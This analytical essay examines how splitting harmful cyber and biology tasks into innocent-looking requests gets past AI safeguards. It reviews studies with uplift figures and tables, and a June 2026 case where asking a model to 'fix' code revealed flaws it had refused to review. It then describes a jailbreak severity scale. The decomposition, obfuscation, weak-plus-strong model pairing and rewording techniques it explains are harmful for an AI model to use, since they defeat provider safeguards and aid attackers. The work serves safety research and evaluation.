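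So the argument needs the stronger premise that a provider would be willing to answer each part for a stranger. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, give some reason to doubt that this premise usually holds. They had a small model split hard biosecurity questions into innocent-looking ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% of the original questions and 42% of the parts, and GPT-5 answered about 1% and 48%. Each model left more than half of the parts unanswered. Some of the refusals may have been mistakes, and a better planner might have chosen less suspicious parts, but many of these parts were probably still harmful, though less so than the whole.

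Programming seems to fit the premise better. Sun and colleagues began with 491 small cyber tasks that two commercial models refused outright. When they requested the parts separately, tasks dropped out because the code failed, not because the model refused. They also had models rewrite the attack requests in harmless settings, which produced innocent requests for the same code. This shows that an innocent person could ask for each part, but it doesn't show how many innocent people do.

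### Facts and working code

Glukhov and colleagues tested their measure on multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, where knowing the right option completes the task. The measure can in principle cover code if every program that does the job counts as a correct answer. But an exploit with one wrong step may achieve nothing. An attacker who becomes more confident about how the exploit should work has made progress by this measure, but may still have nothing usable.

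The 491 cyber tasks are a better test of this premise because Sun and colleagues required every part to pass its own tests and the assembled program to pass a separate one. They succeeded with 262 tasks, or 53%. Each part got one attempt and nobody repaired the failed parts, so a competent programmer would probably have fixed some of the remaining programs. But these programs needed only two to six parts each, far fewer than the 16 steps in *ExploitBench*.

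### The context that a split request leaves out

Someone who splits a task has to know how the pieces fit together. The 2023 paper by Glukhov and colleagues gives an extreme example, in which an attacker requests a program one character at a time. No provider would refuse to print a single character, but an attacker who knew which characters to request, and in what order, would already have the program. A task can therefore meet the formal definition of a split without the model giving any uplift. Splitting helps an attacker only if planning and assembling the work is easier than doing the parts.

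In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a model with its refusals removed successfully planned tasks that it could not complete directly. However, each task came with a list of the outputs it required, and the plan consisted of one request per output, so the model already had much of the structure. An exploit for an unfamiliar flaw comes with no such list, and the right next step often depends on what the last one revealed.

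The model may also give a worse answer if it doesn't know what the code is for. A user can supply the missing context, but then the filter receives it too. The more of the plan a request has to include to get a useful answer, the less it resembles the maintainer's request, and the weaker the argument becomes.

### Screening the answers

Screening answers as well as requests helps when a model adds something harmful that the user didn't ask for, but it doesn't help when the answer is what a legitimate user needs. Sun and colleagues prove that if the same requests go to the same model, the answers provide no evidence about who will combine them. The proof also covers anything else the provider computes from those requests, including the activations that Anthropic's probe checks.

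The provider can still change what the answer contains. OpenAI's approach, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), trains the model to judge its own answer instead of guessing the user's intent. The model can then discuss a dual-use subject in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail. Each answer reveals less, but it may be enough for a student who wants to understand memory errors. The maintainer needs the faulty line and a file that triggers it, so this approach probably works better for explanations than for code.

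### What an imperfect filter can still do

The argument rules out a filter that judges requests one at a time and stops every split task without ever blocking legitimate work. Filters that judge requests one at a time may still be useful, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that machine-learning filters can make attacks harder.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach a similar position from computability theory in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They prove that no guardrail can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one while allowing all the others, and that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. They suggest measuring safety by the effort an attacker needs to construct a dangerous input, counting both the length of the program that produces it and the time that program takes to run. They concede that this measure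 would be impractical to calculate, but it is closer to what a provider wants to know than whether a successful attack exists.

A filter that blocks only undivided requests already imposes some of that effort, because the attacker has to plan the split, test the pieces and repair the ones that don't fit. In the experiment with 491 tasks, a single pass at this failed nearly half the time. An attacker who eventually succeeds may still lose time, and if the exploit targets a flaw with a published patch, users who update during the delay are safe from it.

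## Experiments on how much refused help split requests recover

The formal argument shows that a filter on single requests must miss some split tasks, but not how much an attacker gains by splitting one. Researchers have tried to measure this by giving models harmful tasks whole, then in parts, and comparing the results. In three studies published between 2024 and 2026, splitting recovered a good deal of the help that the models had refused. None of the studies covered exploits for real vulnerabilities, and the size of the gain depends heavily on what the attacker could have done without the guarded model.

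### Measuring the gain

Brown and colleagues express uplift as a formula. They imagine an attacker who has a weak model that will attempt anything, such as a small open-weight model without refusals, and who can also send requests to a strong model with safeguards. For a set of harmful tasks T,

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

Here r_attack(T) is the share of the tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak(T) is the share the weak model completes alone. Their difference, Δ(T), is the uplift.

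The formula does not include the strong model's refusal rate. An attacker who can get the same work done in pieces still gets a lot of uplift from a model that refuses 99% of harmful tasks. If a free model would have done the job just as well, the strong model gives no uplift, even if it refuses nothing.

To study split requests with this measure, researchers need tasks that meet three conditions. The strong model must refuse them, because otherwise the attacker could simply ask. They must be too hard for the weak model, because otherwise the attacker wouldn't need the strong one. And the strong model must be able to do them with its safeguards off, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether an attack failed because of the safeguards or because the model couldn't do the task.

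Older tests often lack at least one of these. Glukhov and colleagues had studied split questions using WMDP, a multiple-choice test. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions, so there were almost no refusals to get around. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, is too easy for weak models. With a simple jailbreak, most models, including the weak ones, scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime requests.

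### A guarded model paired with a weak one

Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested what happens when an attacker gives the difficult part to a capable guarded model and the harmful part to a weak model that rarely refuses. In the coding experiments, the guarded models were the three versions of Claude 3, and the weak ones were open-weight models from Meta and Mistral.

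In the first coding experiment, the attacker wants a program that does a particular job but contains a deliberate vulnerability, perhaps to slip into an open-source project. The 300 tasks combined 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus refused all of them, and Meta's Llama 2 70B alone succeeded at 2%. When Opus wrote the ordinary program and Llama added the flaw, they succeeded at 43%.

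The improvement might have come just from working in two steps, so Jones and colleagues also had Llama do both steps. It refused only 3% of the time but succeeded only 3.3% of the time. Llama was willing to do the work but mostly couldn't write a good enough program, and Opus had supplied that skill without producing anything harmful.

Llama 2 70B paired with Opus had the largest gain in the vulnerable-code experiment, at about 40 percentage points. The success rate of Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, rose from 24.3% alone to 49.7% with Opus, and that of Mixtral 8x7B rose from 25.3% to 31.3%. An attacker would presumably start with the best weak model available, so it is fairer to compare the best pair, at 49.7%, with the best weak model alone, at 25.3%. That gives an uplift of about 24 percentage points, well below the gain for Llama.

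A second experiment, closer to offensive work, had 130 tasks that each required a short hacking script. Mixtral alone succeeded at 10.8% of them and Opus alone at 1.5%, while Mixtral with help from Opus succeeded at 21.5%. Jones and colleagues found similar gains for explicit images and for tweets meant to manipulate simulated readers.

The success rates are rough. Claude 3 Opus wrote the coding tasks, and GPT-4 judged whether each program worked by reading it. Nobody ran the programs against a target. The researchers thought it would be too expensive to hire experts to label all 12,000 outputs of the first experiment, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without an AI model's help. If GPT-4 overrates polished code, its judgments would favour the pairs, but they would have to be badly wrong to explain the gap between 3% and 43%.

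The tasks may not have needed splitting. According to Brown and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the example tasks in the paper. Jones and colleagues stated a malicious purpose when they requested the whole task, which may explain many of Claude 3's refusals. An attacker who could get the same code by leaving out the purpose would have no reason to split the request.

Planting a vulnerability also differs from exploiting one because the person planting it decides where it goes. An exploit writer has to work with a flaw that somebody else left by accident, in a program the writer can't change.

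### Fifty biology questions

Brown and colleagues built their own questions to have all three properties. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones. They kept a question only if three strong models that seldom refuse agreed on the answer, a version of Claude Sonnet refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts. About 1% of the candidates met these conditions.

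On fifty multiple-choice biology questions, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when it received them whole and 50.6% when it received them in parts. The gain on a separate set of cybersecurity questions was modest. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to refusals, since the models refused far fewer of the cybersecurity questions to begin with and splitting had less to recover. There were also only 15 cybersecurity questions, so each one moves the score by almost 7 percentage points.

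The table gives the biology results for all seven guarded models. The middle column shows whichever of four jailbreaks worked best on each model. Every method could send the strong model at most 12 requests per question.

| Guarded model | Whole question (% correct) | Best jailbreak (% correct) | Split question (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
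| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Splitting helped most with the models that scored lowest on whole questions, and those scores were low mainly because the models refused to answer. It hardly helped with o3-mini. Splitting worked clearly better than a jailbreak against GPT-5 and o3. A good jailbreak did about as well as splitting against the two Claude models, and better than splitting against Gemini. Splitting therefore seems most useful to an attacker when a developer has already made its model hard to jailbreak. Brown and colleagues also found split questions harder to detect than jailbreaks.

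GPT-5's uplift was roughly 25 points, because the attacker's weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored about as well as guessing, which would get 25% right. The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift because refusals count as wrong answers, which put GPT-5's initial score far below chance. In a stricter comparison, Qwen split the questions and answered the parts itself, getting between 28% and 33% right. Measured against the top of that range, GPT-5's answers added about 17 points.

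The test had only fifty questions, so a different set of the same kind could easily have produced a figure 14 points higher or lower. The answer key is also uncertain, because the researchers relied on agreement between models instead of asking biologists. Neither problem is big enough to explain the jump for GPT-5, but both make an uplift of 17 or 25 points less certain.

### The attacker's other models

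The choice of weak model can make more difference than the safeguards. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four larger open-weight models in the attacker's role. One of them, Llama 3.1-405B, got 34% of the questions right by itself and 71% with help from GPT-5. Its uplift was

0.71 − 0.34 = 0.37,

or 37 percentage points. Another, Qwen3-235B, got 73% right by itself and also 73% with GPT-5's help, so the uplift was zero. GPT-5 and the questions were the same in both cases. The second attacker simply had less to gain.

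Even the 37-point uplift is probably too high. Llama scored only 34% partly because it refused some of the questions, and Brown and colleagues note that anyone with an open-weight model can remove its refusals with modest retraining. That would raise Llama's score and shrink the uplift. Qwen2.5-72B, an older and smaller model than Qwen3-235B, got 68% right alone. So the questions were too hard only for weak models like those the researchers had used to select them, and larger models that anyone could download at the time answered most of them.

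Open-weight models are now good at writing exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since November 2026, solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test. An attacker who can run a model like that may get little from sending pieces of the job to a guarded one. But a model of that size needs expensive hardware, and Brown and colleagues point out that a guarded model can help even an attacker who has an equally good model. In their example, the attacker's computer produces about one word fragment per second and the provider's produces 100, so the provider's can try many more approaches in work that involves a lot of trial and error. The provider may also connect its model to better tools.

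All three studies used software, not people, as the attacker. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can serve as a cheap, imperfect stand-in for a person without expertise. A competent programmer would plan a split better than Qwen2.5-7B does, which raises r_attack, but would also get further with no model at all, which raises the baseline, so the uplift could be larger or smaller.

### The cost of splitting

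Brown and colleagues showed that splitting a question makes the answer worse when the strong model would have answered it anyway. They used GPT-4.1 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x22B as the weak one. Splitting raised the score on the harmful questions, which GPT-4.1 did not answer whole in this experiment. On ordinary WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 does answer, splitting scored lower than asking directly.

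The likely reason is that the weaker model, Mixtral, did the first and last steps. It had to decide what to ask before it had any of the answers. GPT-4.1 then handled each part separately, so it couldn't notice that Mixtral had left out the fact that mattered. Mixtral then combined the answers and chose an option. A mistake in either of Mixtral's steps could lead to a wrong answer on a question that GPT-4.1 would have got right.

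The gains on refused questions must come mostly from getting answers that the strong model would otherwise have withheld. If splitting worked just by giving the models more chances to think, it should have improved results on ordinary questions too, but it made them worse.

An attacker who splits a task to avoid the strong model's refusals therefore loses some of that model's ability. With multiple-choice questions, splitting was worthwhile only where refusals were common. This may not hold for long tasks, where smaller pieces can be easier to get right.

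### Harmful tasks for AI agents

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested split tasks on agents, which are models that carry out work with software tools. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories, shared files and a chat service. Nearly half involve falsifying audit records or committing financial crimes, and the rest include data theft, sabotage and harassment.

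GPT-4o divided each task into an average of six parts. The agent received each part in a fresh session, as if it had come from a different account. It could build on earlier parts only through the changes it had made to the simulated systems. A task counted as complete if the systems' final state passed every check. Fixed rules decided three-quarters of the checks, and GPT-4o judged the rest, at least in part.

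| Agent | Refused whole task (%) | Refused any part (%) | Completed whole task (%) | Completed divided task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

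Excluding Qwen3-Coder-30B, which refused few whole tasks, the models' refusal rates fell from 88–96% on whole tasks to 6–17% on divided ones. Their completion rates rose from almost zero to 43–68%.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol completed fewer divided tasks than the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. They refused parts of the tasks more often, which could explain about a third of the gap between Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 and just over half of the gap between GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5-mini. Most of their failures were mistakes, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. Across all seven agents, at least two-thirds of the unfinished divided tasks involved no refusal.

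An attentive attacker could probably rescue some of these failed tasks. When a mistake by GPT-5-mini caused a task to fail, the first error came in the last third of the parts 57% of the time. In one task, the agent misread a reply, passed the wrong value to every later step and reported success throughout. A person checking the results between parts might have caught the error.

The weak model in this study, an 8-billion-parameter Llama with its refusals removed, attempted every whole task and completed none, so the formula gives GPT-5-mini an uplift of the full 68 points. But the researchers did not give Llama the divided tasks, which GPT-4o had planned, so some of the 68 points may come from GPT-4o's plan rather than GPT-5-mini's work. Brown and colleagues could separate the two because they had Qwen answer its own parts.

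The results for Qwen3-Coder-30B suggest that the plan does matter. It completed 15.7% of the whole tasks and 32.0% of the divided ones. If it had attempted the tasks it refused and succeeded at its usual rate, it would have completed about 21%, so refusals explain only part of the gain. The rest probably came from splitting the work into shorter jobs, which seems to have made it easier. Splitting made the multiple-choice questions harder, but it probably helped here because the planner was capable and the tasks fall naturally into steps.

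GLM-5.3's public weights also make it relevant to the baseline. It completed 53% of the divided tasks, more than Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6-sol. On these tasks, someone able to run GLM-5.3 would have had no reason to send the pieces to either of those models, and would have gained only about 15 percentage points by using GPT-5-mini.

DecompBench probably also makes splitting look easier than it usually is. Kothamasu and colleagues wrote its tasks to divide cleanly, starting from 335 operations that are harmless individually. They also tested three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, an earlier benchmark whose tasks were not designed to be split. The agents completed 30–33% of those tasks when given them whole and 45–51% when given them in parts. The gain was smaller than on DecompBench partly because the agents refused fewer of the whole tasks, but also because they refused more of the split ones.

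GPT-4o also disguised what some of the parts were for, so the experiment measured the combined effect of decomposition and obfuscation. Three classifiers each passed about 97% of the 1,522 parts. A task is more likely to be flagged than a single part, because the average task has six parts. If a classifier had a 3% chance of flagging each part, independently of the others, it would flag at least one part in about one task out of six.

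### From these tests to exploits

Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of exploit development because the correct answer is listed, and random guessing is right a quarter of the time. An exploit writer has no list of options and must produce code that runs. The 15 cyber questions measured knowledge about attacks, and a model could answer them all without being able to write an exploit for any real program.

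DecompBench requires agents to act, but mostly by using software as its makers intended, whereas exploit development means making a program do something nobody designed it to do. The agent starts inside the workplace with tools for its databases and files, and the harm comes from what it does with them. GPT-4o could also plan every part of the task before the agent began, which is seldom possible when exploiting an unfamiliar flaw.

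Security institutes have had similar trouble with simulations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions that its self-contained cyber tasks cover only some of the abilities relevant to real attacks. After Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, proved able to exploit poorly defended systems, AISI also concluded that undefended test networks would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It plans to add active monitoring and incident response, and to track how AI-enabled searches for vulnerabilities perform on real systems.

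*ExploitGym* (2026) tests agents on real vulnerabilities, with 898 tasks based on flaws that affected popular software. The agent starts roughly where the image library's maintainer stopped, with an input that triggers the flaw, and has to turn it into an exploit that runs code without permission. Researchers can switch the usual defences on or off. The version that Anthropic ran in September 2026 had 869 tasks: 502 on ordinary programs, 181 on Chrome's V8 engine and 186 on the Linux kernel. To succeed, an agent had to read a secret that the test generated during the run. Agents sometimes got in through a different flaw from the one they were given, so an AI judge also checked that they had used the right one.

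This kind of scoring would suit a study of split requests, because an exploit assembled from innocent answers either retrieves the secret or doesn't. But the tests that laboratories have published on real vulnerabilities gave the model the whole task. The closest to a test of safeguards is Anthropic's ExploitBench run from June 2026, in which Fable 5's safeguards flagged nearly every attempt. Each attempt took place in one conversation with an openly offensive goal. Anthropic reports that US government testers also found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. These results are good evidence that Fable 5 refuses whole exploit tasks, which is one of the three properties a valid test needs, but they aren't evidence about how it responds when the parts are requested separately.

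Anthropic's figures give an upper limit on what splitting could recover. If an attacker could use split requests to get all of Mythos 5's ability in the Firefox test from Fable 5, the uplift over Opus 4.8 would be 88.4 − 8.8 = 79.6 percentage points. If splitting lost half of the successes, the uplift would be about 35 points. Mythos 5.1 raised the rate to 245 of 250 trials, or 98%, so the limit for the September model is about 89 points. Nobody has published a measurement of where in that range a real attacker would fall. The baseline is also uncertain, because Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and an attacker might use an open-weight model instead.

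The range of refused requests has also changed since June. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks searching for them in compiled programs, because Anthropic considers that kind of search more typical of attackers. A new test on open-source software would therefore have to start with a known flaw and measure only the work of turning it into an exploit, since finding the flaw is no longer refused.

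Sun and colleagues came closer to a direct test than any of the three studies here, because they ran the assembled programs. But their tasks were small, and none required an exploit for a flaw in real software. A direct test would ask a guarded model to exploit the same real vulnerabilities both in single requests and in parts, and would let the attacker revise the plan after each answer. It would also need a run in which the attacker's own weak model answers the same parts, to show how much of the exploit came from the guarded model and how much from a good plan.

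## The June 2026 test in which a request to fix code got past a filter

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to find flaws in code that it had declined to review. They got around its safeguards in a much simpler way than the split requests tested in simulations. The US government responded with export controls, and Fable 5 went offline for nearly three weeks.

### From release to return

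Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. It had told the government about the release several times in advance, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials to share a report on how its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter personally, according to press reports collected by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

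Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, with no explanation beyond a national security threat. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter putting both models under export controls, which restrict the supply of goods and technology to foreigners. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

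The controls covered every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Nolan reports that the US government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had retrained a classifier to block the technique, and Fable 5 came back on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable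 5 and Mythos 5*. The approval suggests that the government was satisfied with the new safeguards, but it doesn't show whether officials had come to share Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was.

### What the researchers asked for

Most of the public detail about the test comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. Anthropic privately gave Moussouris the Amazon paper and asked for an opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. When they then asked the models to fix the code, Fable 5 wrote patches. The researchers took several manual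 steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the patches.

Anthropic confirms that Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how the flaw could be exploited. Moussouris's account is the only source for the wording of the two requests, the refusal of the first one, the choice of code and the manual steps. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) gives the same details but takes them from Moussouris's post.

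Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, so she is well qualified to judge the paper. But Anthropic picked her as a reviewer, and she had signed an open letter against the controls before she published. These are reasons to be careful with her opinion of the test, though there is less reason to doubt her description of it, which Amazon or the government could easily have contradicted.

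Her account differs from Anthropic's on one point. She describes partly handmade scripts for testing patches, while Anthropic describes model-written code that demonstrates an exploit. They may well mean the same thing, since a script that tests a patch can also serve as a proof of concept.

The researchers got most of the refused task done with a single ordinary request, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. This was not quite decomposition, since they didn't need to divide the task into several parts. But the request was as hard for a filter to judge as the parts of a split task are, because many programmers send the same request every day.

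### The comparison with weaker models

After the suspension, Anthropic checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. It found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All of the models it tested for the one exploit demonstration could produce it. There were at least eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

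This matters because uplift depends on what an attacker could have done anyway. For the flaws described in Amazon's report, the uplift over Opus 4.8 was about zero, no matter how badly the safeguards had failed.

The flaws limit what the comparison can show, though. If Moussouris's description is right, some were already public and the researchers had planted the others. The models may have seen the public ones in training, and the planted ones may have been easier to spot than accidental flaws. A test that uses easy flaws can't show much difference between a strong model and a weak one.

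Fable 5 has Mythos 5's abilities behind the filter, so someone could also have asked it to fix a program containing a flaw that no weaker model would notice. If the safeguards had let that request through too, the patch would have revealed the flaw. Anthropic says the technique exposed no cyber abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't report trying the same request on code whose flaws are harder to find.

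Even a flaw that only Fable 5 could find would take further work to turn into an attack. Kahn points out that the technique did not unlock the ability that made Mythos notable, which was to find several vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help.

About 100 security professionals signed the open letter, which Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, had organised. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and writing exploits but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Anthropic's comparison supports their claim for the flaws that Amazon reported. Their claim about exploits is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Firefox test, in which Mythos 5 produced full working exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8.

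### Why the parties disagreed

The administration seems to have worried more about the model behind the filter than about the particular flaws. An official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Someone with that view would take little comfort from the fact that Haiku 4.5 could find the same flaws, because the safeguards were all that kept the public from Mythos 5's abilities, and they had failed within days of the release.

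Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access "rather than dismissing as isolated". This complaint about how the company handled a warning could be fair even if the bypass was trivial.

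Nolan also relays a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor could not establish what evidence there was, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered misuse that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was one in which someone was illicitly training another model on its outputs. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion, because Anthropic can't report misuse it doesn't notice, and a request to fix code shows few signs of misuse.

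Amazon has said very little in public. A spokesperson said that governments often seek its advice on security risks because it is a large cloud provider, and that it doesn't share the details. According to Nolan, an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it is unclear whether the test was Amazon's idea. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and worked with the company to review the report during the suspension. It is not publicly known how serious Amazon's researchers thought the bypass was.

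Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It divides jailbreaks into three kinds: minor ones unblock only requests in the safety margin, narrow harmful ones unblock some specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unblock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic puts every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in the minor group. It also says that the US government testers who praised Fable 5's safeguards had tried both the old and the new versions.

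The comparison with weaker models supports this view for the flaws that Amazon reported. It is harder to be sure in advance that every request to fix code will stay inside the safety margin. Under Anthropic's rules, the risk depends on whether other models could also have found the flaw, so the same request could be inside the margin for one program and outside it for another. Which case applies is hard for a filter to determine until the model has found the flaw.

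Moussouris argues that there was no bypass, because the researchers made a defensive request and got a defensive answer. Software maintainers need models to fix a file, explain why the fix matters and write tests to confirm it, and she argues that removing this ability would make a model worse at repairing code. She also points out that export controls can't reach foreign and open-weight models, many of which she expected to match Fable and Mythos within months.

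Moussouris had seen something similar before. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use exports, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She served in the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders.

Her argument is strongest for skills that many models already have. It is weaker for skills that only Mythos 5 had in June 2026, because withholding those could have delayed attackers until other developers caught up. She concludes that the restrictions did nothing to impede attackers. That is probably right about the flaws in the paper, but the paper's evidence doesn't establish it for the model as a whole.

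### The retrained classifier

Moussouris wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour described in the paper. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a classifier that it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. So Moussouris was wrong that a fix was impossible, at least for the technique as Amazon described it, but she was right that a fix would hinder defenders, since the new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

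The 99% figure covers one technique and leaves out the many other ordinary requests whose answers would reveal a flaw. It also describes single attempts. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, independently of one another, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The true risk from repeated attempts is probably lower, because real attempts are unlikely to be independent and Anthropic could easily spot a hundred blocked requests from one account.

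A blocked request also still goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Someone repeating Amazon's test would learn much the same as before, unless Opus 4.8's own checks stopped the request. The new classifier would make much difference only for flaws that Opus 4.8 misses.

Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Judging from Moussouris's account, this appears to be the request Fable 5 refused in Amazon's test, so the researchers would no longer need to reword it.

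### A scale for jailbreak severity

On June 12, the two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass was. Anthropic then began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and in July it published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes, and the levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

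| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they have | Weaker models or other available tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
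| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The first and third axes, capability gain and ease of weaponization, are easy to confuse. Anthropic explains that capability gain concerns expertise in security, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in getting language models to cooperate. A technique may produce expert work even if it takes weeks of clever prompting, or nothing of value even if it is very easy to use.

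The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise it if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because a single output is severe enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer can't fix the problem soon, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

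Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switched off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks would be rated CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a harmless database attack like those in common tutorials would be rated CJS-0.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example comes from this draft. A jailbreak that got a model to find that flaw in December 2021 would rate as severe. One that gets a present-day model to find it has a capability gain of zero and is rated CJS-0, although the model does the same thing in both cases. A severity rating therefore applies only to a particular time and set of competing tools, and a rating from June could be out of date by September.

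### Applying the scale to Amazon's test

If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's technique had a capability gain of zero and was CJS-0. The other three axes then don't matter, though the technique would have scored quite high on some of them. It worked on several flaws, but only for finding and patching them. The prompting took no skill, but the researchers still had to do manual work, and a real attack would have required far more. A programmer could have discovered the technique by accident, and it was in the news within days of the suspension.

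The rating depends almost entirely on whether the gain was zero or just small, because any gain above zero would bring the other three scores into the sum. Officials considering what the same request might reveal in harder code would presumably have given the gain more than zero, while Anthropic, which looked at what the request had actually revealed, would have given it zero. The scale would have helped the two sides see where they disagreed, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute.

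Moussouris's main argument was that the behaviour couldn't be fixed and therefore wasn't worth controlling. Under the scale, however, the lack of a near-term fix is a reason to rate a jailbreak as more severe. Both positions can make sense, because the lack of a fix makes a dangerous behaviour worse, while a harmless one that a developer can't remove is best left alone.

### Split requests on the same scale

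Decomposition is harder to score because the first axis considers a single successful jailbreak. Suppose an attacker sends the five requests about the image library from the earlier example and builds an exploit from the answers. An assessor who scored each answer separately would find that plenty of other tools can explain a crash or patch a function, give each answer a capability gain of zero, and stop there. The whole series would be rated CJS-0, whatever the attacker had built.

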